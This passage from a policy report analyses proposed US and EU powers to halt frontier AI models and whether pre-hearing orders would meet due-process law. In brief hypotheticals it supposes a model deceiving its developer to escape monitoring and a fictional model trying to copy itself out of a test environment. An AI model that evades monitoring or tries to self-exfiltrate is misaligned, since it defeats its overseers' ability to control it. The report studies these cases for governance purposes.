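The bill does more than the FRONTIER Act to make an order work. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability. The agency's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days, so companies might have to comply before the standards come out. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, five times as long as developers would have under the FRONTIER Act, so an official who relied on those reports could easily act too late.

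| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What it can stop | Training, deployment and internal use | Running a model and access to it; training doubtful |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Covered incident that has already occurred |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | No end date |
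| Agency review | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Reconsideration within five days, no hearing required |
| Court review | District court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day per violation; prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day; no criminal penalty |

Executives at very large companies would probably worry more about prison than about the higher fine. A daily fine of $20 million would quickly ruin a company at the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for some time.

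If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. An order issued after a minor covered incident would still be valid. Homeland Security would therefore have less power over the worst dangers than over minor ones. Congress could remove the conflict by adding one sentence to the Kill Switch Act.

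### Support and criticism

Most of the public argument over the FRONTIER Act concerns its audits, its reporting rules and its effect on state law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, says it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI developers, called it the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, but wants state laws to survive until their federal replacements are ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects to overriding state safeguards and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

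According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, employees could report an incident through the confidential channel the bill creates, since it accepts reports from the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs afterwards. This matters for emergency orders because an employee may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, especially if the developer uses it only internally.

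The post also criticizes the bill for letting the government learn about many incidents but act only on large ones. Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, yet an emergency order needs a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The criticism is fair with respect to emergency orders. A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring would have to be reported, but Commerce could halt it only after connecting the deception to a possible catastrophe. That would be difficult in the first days, when officials would know little about why the model had done it.

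Lieu calls the AI Kill Switch Act a "common sense idea". Its main advantage is that officials would have to prove only that an incident had happened, which is easier than proving that a disaster is near. Frazier's complaint that lawmakers have left the power dangerously loose applies more to this bill than to the FRONTIER Act, because only the FRONTIER Act has criteria for ending an order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could in principle shut down a model indefinitely because a company had lost control of it for one afternoon.

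### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House also referred it to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pressed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach.

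Instead, Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, began to rewrite it. On November 19 she released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rewrite would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so the July version of section 8 remained the only published one.

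Press accounts sometimes confuse the versions. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator objected to a three-year override of state laws in the "Frontier AI Act". The three-year limit comes from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The override in the July bill has no end date.

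Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The bill may do better in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Nathaniel Moran, his Republican cosponsor, will help lead a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A new bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

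## What have advocacy groups, scholars and other governments proposed?

The proposals outside Congress range from a year-long national moratorium to an order that lapses after three days unless the government goes to court. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted the broadest proposal in 2024, two years before the House bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a much narrower one in August 2026. European Union law already allows officials to seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model and, in urgent cases, to hear from the company afterwards.

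### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill

The Center for AI Policy wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill for members of Congress to adopt. In the group's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk, so the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. A month earlier, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the group wrote that the bill corresponded to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI, though the group did not agree with everything in that plan.

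The emergency powers would supplement a licensing system. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading on his blog, describes a new federal agency led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The agency would sort AI systems by level of concern. Monitoring would start at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for its hardware, training run, model weights and deployment. Section 558(c) would presumably apply to these permits directly, so the agency could suspend one without warning when public safety required it.

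The bill also has a stopping rule that needs no order. A developer in the middle tier would have to test its model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks. Such a rule raises few questions about hearings, because it applies to everyone and developers know it in advance. Its weakness is that the developer runs the tests and has a reason to want a low score. The bill would make deliberately sabotaging a score a misdemeanor, which Mowshowitz thinks is too lenient.

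The president could declare an emergency lasting up to a year over a national security risk related to AI, and extending it would take an act of Congress. The government could then suspend permits, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, or impose a general moratorium on frontier AI. It could also do anything else consistent with the statute that the administrator judged necessary against "an imminent major security risk".

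The general moratorium goes well beyond the House bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce has to name a model and the activity that makes it dangerous. A moratorium under the 2024 bill could stop Marlow's competitors because of something Marlow's model had done. That may make sense if the danger comes from a technique that every laboratory uses. But then most of the companies that lost money would have done nothing wrong, and a hearing on the facts about their own models would do little to end the halt.

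Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, gives a harsher account of the powers in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He writes that after a presidential declaration the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. If he is right about destruction, it is the most troubling of these powers, because a company that wins its hearing could get back seized chips but not destroyed ones. If officials destroyed the only copy of a model's weights, the company would have to pay for the whole training run again.

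Accounts differ on how long the administrator could act without the president. Chilson says the administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Green-Lowe ran the organisation that wrote the bill, so his figure is probably more reliable, although he was defending the bill against a hostile article. He did not dispute that the powers could be used to shut down the whole industry. Even two months is longer than the 45 days the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order, which covers one developer's model.

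Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power would commit a felony. Mowshowitz puts the prison terms for the bill's felonies at 10 to 25 years. The maximum prison term under the FRONTIER Act is 10 years.

The drafters also wanted to keep judges from loosening the agency's rules. When the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion for frontier AI, a court could weaken or set aside the change only on clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that relaxing the rule would not pose major security risks or that the administrator had exceeded his authority. The clause does not cover emergency orders, but a developer whose model became "high-concern" under a newly tightened definition would have to prove that the model posed no major risk, which is very hard for a system that nobody fully understands.

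Critics attacked the emergency section more than any other part of the bill. Chilson called the powers dictatorial, and Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mowshowitz supports most of the bill, though he thinks several thresholds are too strict. He asked the critics what they would want a president to do after concluding that an AI system posed an imminent threat to human survival. He thinks the government would shut the system down with or without a statute, so Congress might as well write the power openly and let elections check it.

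The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports part of that argument, because officials who lacked a suitable statute improvised by using export law. It also shows why elections are a weak check, since the shutdown lasted eighteen days and the next election was more than four months away. Mowshowitz's question is a strong case for having some emergency power, but it doesn't justify a full year, or a moratorium on companies whose models nobody suspects.

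### What changed in 2025

In April 2025 the group published a new version, the Responsible AI Act. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and narrow AI with limited applications. Developers would need independent auditors to confirm their safeguards before getting a deployment permit. According to the announcement, the act includes "specific procedures for government intervention in the event of an AI emergency", including compensation for innocent parties, but the announcement doesn't specify what would trigger an intervention, which official would be in charge or what the time limit would be.

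The spending threshold makes the 2025 bill much narrower. At $3 an hour for a chip, $1 billion buys roughly 1.2 × 10^27 operations, about twelve times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Only a few companies spend that much, so critics could no longer say that the permits would burden start-ups. But the government might have no emergency power over a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous, unless the drafters gave the emergency section a wider scope than the permits.

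The Center for AI Policy described the new text of its *Model Legislation* (2025) as relatively ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but also as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, wants much more. Chilson's article quotes it as aiming to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". A worldwide moratorium would avoid the problem of evidence that makes emergency orders difficult, but it would give up the benefits of every model that would have been safe.

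### A 72-hour order

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. It proposes that senior federal officials, in offices named by the statute, could hear from their technical advisers and then temporarily halt a developer's training, internal use or release of a model. They could also recall a deployed model or order a specific fix. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would still lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal.

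Under this design the government has to start the court case. If an order reached Marlow on day 1, officials would have to be in court by day 4. Under the FRONTIER Act, Marlow might wait more than a month for a final order before it could sue over the Secretary's findings. Under ARI's rule, Lutnick's Friday-evening letter to Anthropic would have lapsed on Monday evening unless Commerce had filed something, so officials would have had a weekend to write down their reasons. That seems fair when they already hold a report like Amazon's, but it would be hard to do with only a suspicion. The suspicion might still be correct, and supporters of faster action could reasonably complain that the government would sometimes have to let a dangerous model back online because it had missed the filing deadline.

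However, filing a petition is enough to keep the order in force past 72 hours, so the court's deadline for ruling matters more than the 72-hour limit. ARI leaves the length of that deadline to Congress. If Congress chose 30 days, a mistaken halt could last 33 days before anyone outside the government had assessed the evidence, which is not much better than 45.

The test the court would apply is also fairly easy to meet. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be less than it takes to show that the conclusion is probably true. A judge who thought the government was probably wrong might therefore have to uphold the order. ARI also sets no numerical threshold for "severe harm", whereas the FRONTIER Act sets one for catastrophic risk. Congress would have to settle both points in the statute.

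ARI's proposal covers training more clearly than either House bill does. It applies to a developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or started to train, a model intended to use at least 10^26 operations. Because the definition depends on the intended total, an order could apply to a developer before its training run is finished.

ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, since it is meant for dangers that the government's safety standards haven't anticipated. Ordinary halts would come from each developer's own published safety framework, which would have to specify when the developer must stop training or deployment. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should halt until the dispute was resolved. This part of the blueprint could produce far more halts than the emergency orders. A government examiner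 who doubted one of Marlow's safeguards could apparently stop a release by disputing it, with no 72-hour limit and no judge involved. ARI would say that Marlow had accepted this condition in its framework, but Marlow would have had little choice, because the framework would have to meet federal standards.

To give officials better information, the blueprint would also require government examiners to inspect each developer regularly, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks, and to report any imminent risk of severe harm immediately. ARI wants the government to do this work itself because no healthy market of private auditors exists yet. The plan therefore depends on the government hiring enough people who understand frontier models, and ARI concedes that the government will probably need private auditors as the number of developers and inspections grows.

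### Incident regimes and release tests

Governments can also reach emergency decisions faster by defining the warning signs in advance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before they release a frontier system, explaining why the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would, "if appropriate", coordinate an emergency containment.

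For example, Marlow might have claimed that Marlow 3 would refuse to help anyone attack industrial software. The logs would show that claim to be false on the day they arrived, so the agency would not first have to estimate how many people an attack might kill. The definition is broad, though, because even a trivial jailbreak would weaken a claim, and developers would respond by making fewer claims. That breadth is tolerable when the consequence is a report, but not when it is a shutdown. The design includes no standard for when containment is appropriate, and an agency that coordinates a response does not necessarily have the power to order one.

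Developers' own proposals disagree over whether testing should lead to a binding decision. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint could not block one, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. An advantage of testing before release is that the developer loses no existing customers. But it would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, which had reportedly passed government testing.

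### The European Union's power to have a model withdrawn

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the test for withdrawal is looser than the test for mitigation, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure.

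Although the measure is called a request, a provider that fails to comply, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply in August 2026.

Several steps would normally come first. An independent panel of scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, including through its programming interface. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may, but need not, open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This resembles how Anthropic got its models back in June, except that the procedure is published.

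The right to be heard comes from Article 94, which applies a rule from the EU's general law on product safety checks. Officials must give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. If health, safety or another protected public interest makes the matter too urgent for that, officials can act first, but they must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The EU can therefore already act against a general-purpose model without a prior hearing. This power is closer to an emergency halt order than anything in current US law, although the rule sets no deadline in days for the later hearing and no expiry date for the measure.

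The EU power is also narrower than the American proposals. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not use Article 93 to stop a training run. A withdrawal would remove a model only from the European market, so Marlow could keep serving American customers. That would reduce the developer's losses from a mistaken halt but do little to stop an attacker who can reach the model from elsewhere.

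China's February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The list concerns monitoring and prevention, so officials are expected to prepare for such incidents, but it does not in itself authorise them to shut down a model.

The table compares the designs that include some power to stop or contain a model.

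| Design | Trigger | Who acts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024, presidential emergency | National security risk related to AI | President, through the new agency | Up to one year; longer only with Congress |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024, agency acting alone | Imminent AI threat | Administrator of the new agency | Two months without presidential approval, according to Green-Lowe; six months, according to Chilson |
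| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | "AI emergency", undefined in the announcement | Federal government; official not named | Not stated in the announcement |
| ARI, 2026 | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named by statute | 72 hours, then a fixed period while a court decides |
| Academic incident regime, 2025 | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Government agency, by coordinating containment | Not specified |
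| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed end; prompt review if officials act before a hearing |

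## When does the US Constitution let officials act before a hearing?

All the American proposals would let officials halt a model before its developer gets a hearing. Due process usually requires the hearing first, but since 1908 the Supreme Court has repeatedly let officials act first when delay would endanger the public, provided a fair hearing follows. Under those precedents, an emergency halt statute with clear criteria and prompt review would probably survive a challenge. A particular order could still fail, especially one against an unfinished training run, where officials usually have more time and less evidence.

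### From spoiled poultry to strip mines

The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health officials told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten and wanted to destroy. The company refused because the city's ordinance gave it no chance to argue first that the meat was sound. It also denied that there was an emergency, since the frozen poultry would keep for three months, long enough to hold a hearing. The Court ruled for the city. Waiting for a hearing would have meant having someone guard the barrels, and the justices left it largely to the legislature to decide whether the danger could wait.

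The owner could still sue the officials for the value of the poultry, and they would have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat. The officials had also blockaded the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods, until the company gave up the barrels. The Court called the blockade "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

*Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) concerned a financial danger. Federal officials took over a savings and loan association in Long Beach, California, without notice, and later accused its managers of falsifying records and using the association for personal gain. Shareholders replied that the officials had acted out of malice. The Court allowed the takeover, mainly because an institution that depends on credit cannot keep it during an investigation. It also relied on the long custom of such takeovers in banking and on the association's acceptance of a federal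 charter containing the rules it was now attacking. Neither of these additional reasons applies to AI developers, who have no such charter and work in a field with no such custom.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) went further, because the product was harmless. In late 1948 the government seized Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins, eleven times. Officials objected only to the sales booklet. An early version claimed that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" ailments from asthma to deafness. The law allowed repeated seizures once an official found probable cause (reasonable grounds) to believe that the labelling would mislead and harm buyers. The Court held that where only property is at stake, a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage" are enough. It added that Congress could let officials act first even if the danger was not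 obvious or immediate.

The government had to do more in *Ewing* than it would under the FRONTIER Act. The official's finding had no effect until the Attorney General agreed to sue, and every seizure began a lawsuit in which the company could contest the government's case. Under the bill, Commerce could halt a model for 45 days without going to court. Even so, Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that officials brought many suits to harass the company and damage its business before anyone heard its defense, and the majority never dealt with that finding. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the June 2026 order.

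The closest precedent for an AI halt order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), in which officials stopped an activity instead of seizing goods. Federal law required the Secretary of the Interior to close all or part of a surface mine immediately if an inspection revealed a violation that endangered the public, or that could "reasonably be expected" to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress wanted to prevent disasters like the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia, when a coal-waste dam collapsed and killed 124 people. A company could ask for temporary relief, the Secretary had five days to answer, and a court could review a refusal. The closure lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

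A trial judge had struck down the power, partly because officials had closed one company's operations three times and lost each case on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court took those reversals as a sign that the review worked. It said that a pattern of abuse might be different, but that three mistakes did not amount to one. An AI regulator might issue so few orders that no developer could show a pattern.

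The Court also said the question was whether the procedure could provide due process, not whether a particular order was right. That would hurt developers under the FRONTIER Act, because the only lawsuit the Act clearly allows on the first day is a challenge to the constitutionality of the emergency power itself, which is the hardest kind of claim to win after *Hodel*.

### The three-factor test

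Courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the procedures used will take that interest away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

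In rough terms, the government owes an extra safeguard if the losses it would prevent exceed the cost and delay it would cause.

Eldridge lost his federal disability benefits because officials decided he was no longer disabled. He wanted a full hearing before the payments stopped, but the Court refused. It reasoned that he would get all the missed payments back if he won later, and that whether he was disabled was mostly a medical question, which doctors could answer reliably in writing, with X-rays and laboratory results. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

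*Mathews* gives less support to an order issued without notice than its result suggests. Before stopping the payments, the agency told recipients its tentative conclusion, summarized the evidence, let their representatives see the file and invited a written reply. The Court decided only that these steps were enough without an oral hearing first.

In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court used the test to uphold a procedure that gave drivers no chance to respond beforehand. Massachusetts suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the police reported that he had refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. He could have a hearing as soon as he surrendered the licence. The majority thought mistakes were unlikely, because an officer who asks for the test can see whether the driver refuses. It also thought that the suspension was short enough, given the immediate hearing,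 and that the state had a strong interest in safe roads. Massachusetts could have pursued that interest in other ways too, but the Court held that a state need not take an "all or nothing" approach to a hazard. Justice Potter Stewart and three others dissented, objecting that drivers lost their licences solely on a policeman's version of events.

In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), state police in Pennsylvania arrested a university policeman on a felony drug charge, and the university suspended him without pay the same day. The charges were dismissed within a week, but he had no chance to give his side for another 17 days. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state has a significant interest in immediately suspending people in posts of "great public trust" who face felony charges (Education Week, 1997). According to the UNC School of Government, the Court gave most weight to the fact that the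 arrest and charges had already shown reasonable grounds for the suspension. People outside the university had checked the accusation before it acted. The Court left open whether the university should have heard him sooner after the charges were dismissed.

### Where acting first was unconstitutional

In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault persuaded a judge to place a legal claim on Doehr's house as security for damages he might win. Doehr learned of the claim only afterwards. State law did not require the plaintiff to show any urgency, such as a planned sale of the house. The Supreme Court found the procedure unconstitutional because a judge who has read only one side's account of a fight can easily get it wrong, and because only a private interest was at stake.

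*United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) is a more serious warning for regulators, because the officials had good evidence. Good had pleaded guilty to a drug offence after police found marijuana in his Hawaii home. More than four years later, federal officials persuaded a magistrate that they had probable cause, and seized the house without telling him. The Court held that they should have given him notice and a hearing first. A house cannot be moved or hidden, and the government could have prevented a sale or further crime by milder means, such as filing a notice of its claim or getting a restraining order. The government also stood to keep the property, which gave it a reason to be careless about mistakes.

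In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials in Puerto Rico to seize a yacht without warning because it could have been sailed away. Model weights are similar, because a developer can copy or publish them within hours.

However, officials cannot rely on vague evidence just because a matter is urgent. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they deposited money to cover possible claims. According to Mark and Scher, the state argued that it was protecting accident victims from judgments they could never collect. The Court still required officials to first consider whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable.

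| Case | Result | Reason for haste | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *North American Cold Storage* | Allowed | People might eat the meat | Health officials' judgment of the poultry |
| *Fahey* | Allowed | An investigation could destroy the association's credit | Supervisors' findings about management |
| *Ewing* | Allowed | Sales would continue during the lawsuits | The wording of a booklet |
| *Hodel* | Allowed | A mine could cause a disaster | Federal inspection |
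| *Mackey* | Allowed | Drunk drivers stay on the road | Officer's report of a refusal |
| *Gilbert* | Allowed | Public trust in the police | Arrest and felony charge |
| *Bell* | Unconstitutional | Victims might go unpaid | The accident, without any finding of fault |
| *Doehr* | Unconstitutional | None shown | One side's account of a fight |
| *Good* | Unconstitutional | None; the house could not move | Guilty plea from years before |

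In the cases the government won, a public official took responsibility for the decision, a statute or established practice limited what that official could do, and the owner could contest the decision afterwards. The evidence was usually something another person could check. *Good* shows that strong evidence and a magistrate's approval do not make up for a lack of urgency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) and *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court considered how soon the later hearing must be held.

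The D.C. Circuit would hear appeals under both House bills, so its rulings matter most after the Supreme Court's. It rejected Anthropic's due process claim in September 2026, but that case concerned military procurement. The court might defer less to a civilian department regulating a commercial product.

An older D.C. Circuit ruling, *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), is probably more useful for predicting how the court would treat halt orders. It upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's power to order companies to clean up toxic waste without a hearing. A company that thought an order was wrong could refuse to obey, and the agency would then have to prove its case in court before the company paid any fine. The court also held that a fall in a company's share price or credit rating after an order is not a loss of property.

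The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a Supreme Court brief, called this kind of unilateral order "an aberration among administrative law statutes". The FRONTIER Act would be even harsher because it would not let a developer disobey a final order and then contest it. The bill's own hearing would therefore matter much more, and it would have to be fair.

### An order against a deployed model

Suppose Marlow 3 now has five million users. After receiving the customer's logs, federal testers ask the model for help attacking grid software, and in 6 of 50 attempts it gives them instructions. Commerce orders Marlow to stop serving the model that evening. Marlow says the instructions would not work on real equipment.

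Marlow holds no federal licence, so it cannot claim an entitlement to one. But it owns the weights and has customer contracts and goodwill, all of which courts treat as property. The government could reply that it has taken none of these things. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), a federal court in Tennessee made that distinction under the same mining law, noting that the government only orders an operator to stop and does not take control of the property. The Supreme Court also said in 1999 that doing business is not property in itself, though a company's assets are. These arguments might weaken Marlow's property interest but probably would not eliminate it, since the justices in *Hodel* still asked whether an emergency excused the lack of a hearing.

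Marlow's interest is weightier than Eldridge's in one respect, because nobody would compensate it for lost sales if it won. Its customers would lose access too, but they probably could not demand a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents had no right to a hearing when the government stopped paying their nursing home, even though many would have to move. A judge could still count the disruption to five million people as part of the public interest.

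The risk of error depends on which part of the evidence Marlow disputes. Anyone with access to the model can easily check whether it gave the instructions by repeating the test, so a mistake there is about as unlikely as it was in *Mackey*. Whether the instructions would help a real attacker requires expert judgment. The doctors in *Mathews* used accepted diagnostic techniques on patients they had examined, but AI testers often disagree about what a result means. If officials had given Anthropic the Amazon report and a day to reply in June 2026, it could have shown them its tests of weaker models before the order.

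Suppose that waiting a day for Marlow's written reply would cut the chance of a mistaken halt by ten percentage points, and that such a halt would cost Marlow $100 million. The reply is then worth about $10 million. If an attack on the grid would do $1 billion of damage, the expected damage from waiting a day exceeds that amount only if the chance of an attack on that day is above 1%. Judges don't calculate this way, and they would accept much smaller probabilities if lives were at risk. But the case for skipping the reply depends on the chance of an attack that day, so Commerce should have to explain what it thinks could happen in the next 24 hours.

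A court would probably uphold the order if Commerce had written down a reason of that kind, since the U.S. Supreme Court regards public health and safety as a "paramount governmental interest". It would be less likely to do so if Commerce could easily have blocked questions about grid software and left the rest of the service running. Marlow would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that similar rival models were still on sale, because under *Mackey* the government may address part of a hazard without addressing all of it.

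### An order against an unfinished training run

Calder Labs, another fictional company, is six weeks into a twelve-week training run on 100,000 rented chips. Government evaluators test a checkpoint and report that the model tried to copy itself out of a closed test environment in 3 of 20 trials. Calder says the evaluators had left a working password in a file and that the instructions practically invited the model to use it. The Commerce Department orders Calder to stop training.

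Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize a property interest in a model that does not exist yet. They cite *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a lecturer had no right to a hearing when the university didn't renew his one-year contract. He had hoped to stay, but a property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement". They add that money already spent on development might create such a claim.

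Their argument is weaker for a halt order than for a licence. Calder already has a contract for the chips, code it wrote and a checkpoint that holds six weeks of work, whereas a licence applicant is asking for permission it has never had. At $3 per chip per hour, an idle cluster costs $7.2 million a day, or $324 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. The order would leave the checkpoint intact, but Calder could not get back the rent or the time. A court would probably find that Calder had a property interest, though a less settled one than Marlow's.

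The risk of error is higher than for the deployed model. Even if the test were perfectly designed, which Calder disputes, 3 successes in 20 trials would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Officials would also have to predict how the model will behave after six more weeks of training, which could make it more capable or more obedient. An extra safeguard would add little burden, because the evaluators could remove the password and repeat the trials in a day or two with Calder's engineers watching.

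The urgency of the case depends on which harm Commerce fears. If it fears what customers might do with the finished model, it has six weeks and can forbid Calder to release the weights in the meantime, much like the milder measures the Court preferred in *Good*. If it fears that the model could escape from Calder's network during training, then stopping the run is the obvious remedy, and the case looks more like the yacht case. Commerce would need evidence of that specific risk, such as a weakness in Calder's network that the model could plausibly exploit. Without it, a court could reasonably require notice and a short chance to respond before the halt.

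### Spoiled food and forecasts

The best argument against using these precedents for AI is that they mostly concern dangers people understand. Inspectors can recognize rotten poultry and know how it harms people who eat it. No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale the FRONTIER Act addresses, so officials would have to predict one from tests that experts interpret differently.

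A later hearing may also be much worse at correcting a forecast than at correcting a mistake about existing conditions. A jury in 1908 could decide whether the poultry had been rotten. If officials halt a model and no attack follows, the developer will say the model was harmless and the officials will say the order worked. The hearing officer may be unable to tell who is right. When the Supreme Court allowed officials to act first, it usually assumed someone could find their mistakes afterwards.

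The Court has long allowed officials to act on forecasts. It let them act against frozen poultry in Chicago that was not about to reach consumers, and against Nutrilite, which was harmless. In *Hodel*, it let them close a mine because of damage that had not happened yet. Mark and Scher go further, arguing that uncontrollable AI would be so much more dangerous than diseased food that courts would probably let the government act first if it had evidence of an impending emergency. But their comparison concerns how bad the harm would be, while the difficulty with AI is how sure officials can be that the harm is coming.

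*Hodel* helps regulators less here than it first appears to, because a mine inspector predicts the failure of structures that engineers have studied for generations. The mining statute also defined an imminent danger partly by whether a rational person would expose himself to it while the operator fixed the problem. The U.S. Supreme Court said such criteria reduced the risk of mistakes and found them more specific than others it had upheld. The FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" gives an official less guidance. Judges might accept the phrase, since they have accepted vaguer ones, but a developer could fairly argue that it requires too much guesswork.

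The forecast argument therefore doesn't rule out emergency orders, but it strengthens a developer's claim to see the tests and answer them within days. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids much of the problem because a past incident triggers it, which is closer to a refused breath test than to a prediction. But the Act doesn't guarantee a hearing on the evidence afterwards, and the Court has upheld action without a prior hearing on the understanding that the owner will get one later.

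## What do imminent-hazard laws in other industries require?

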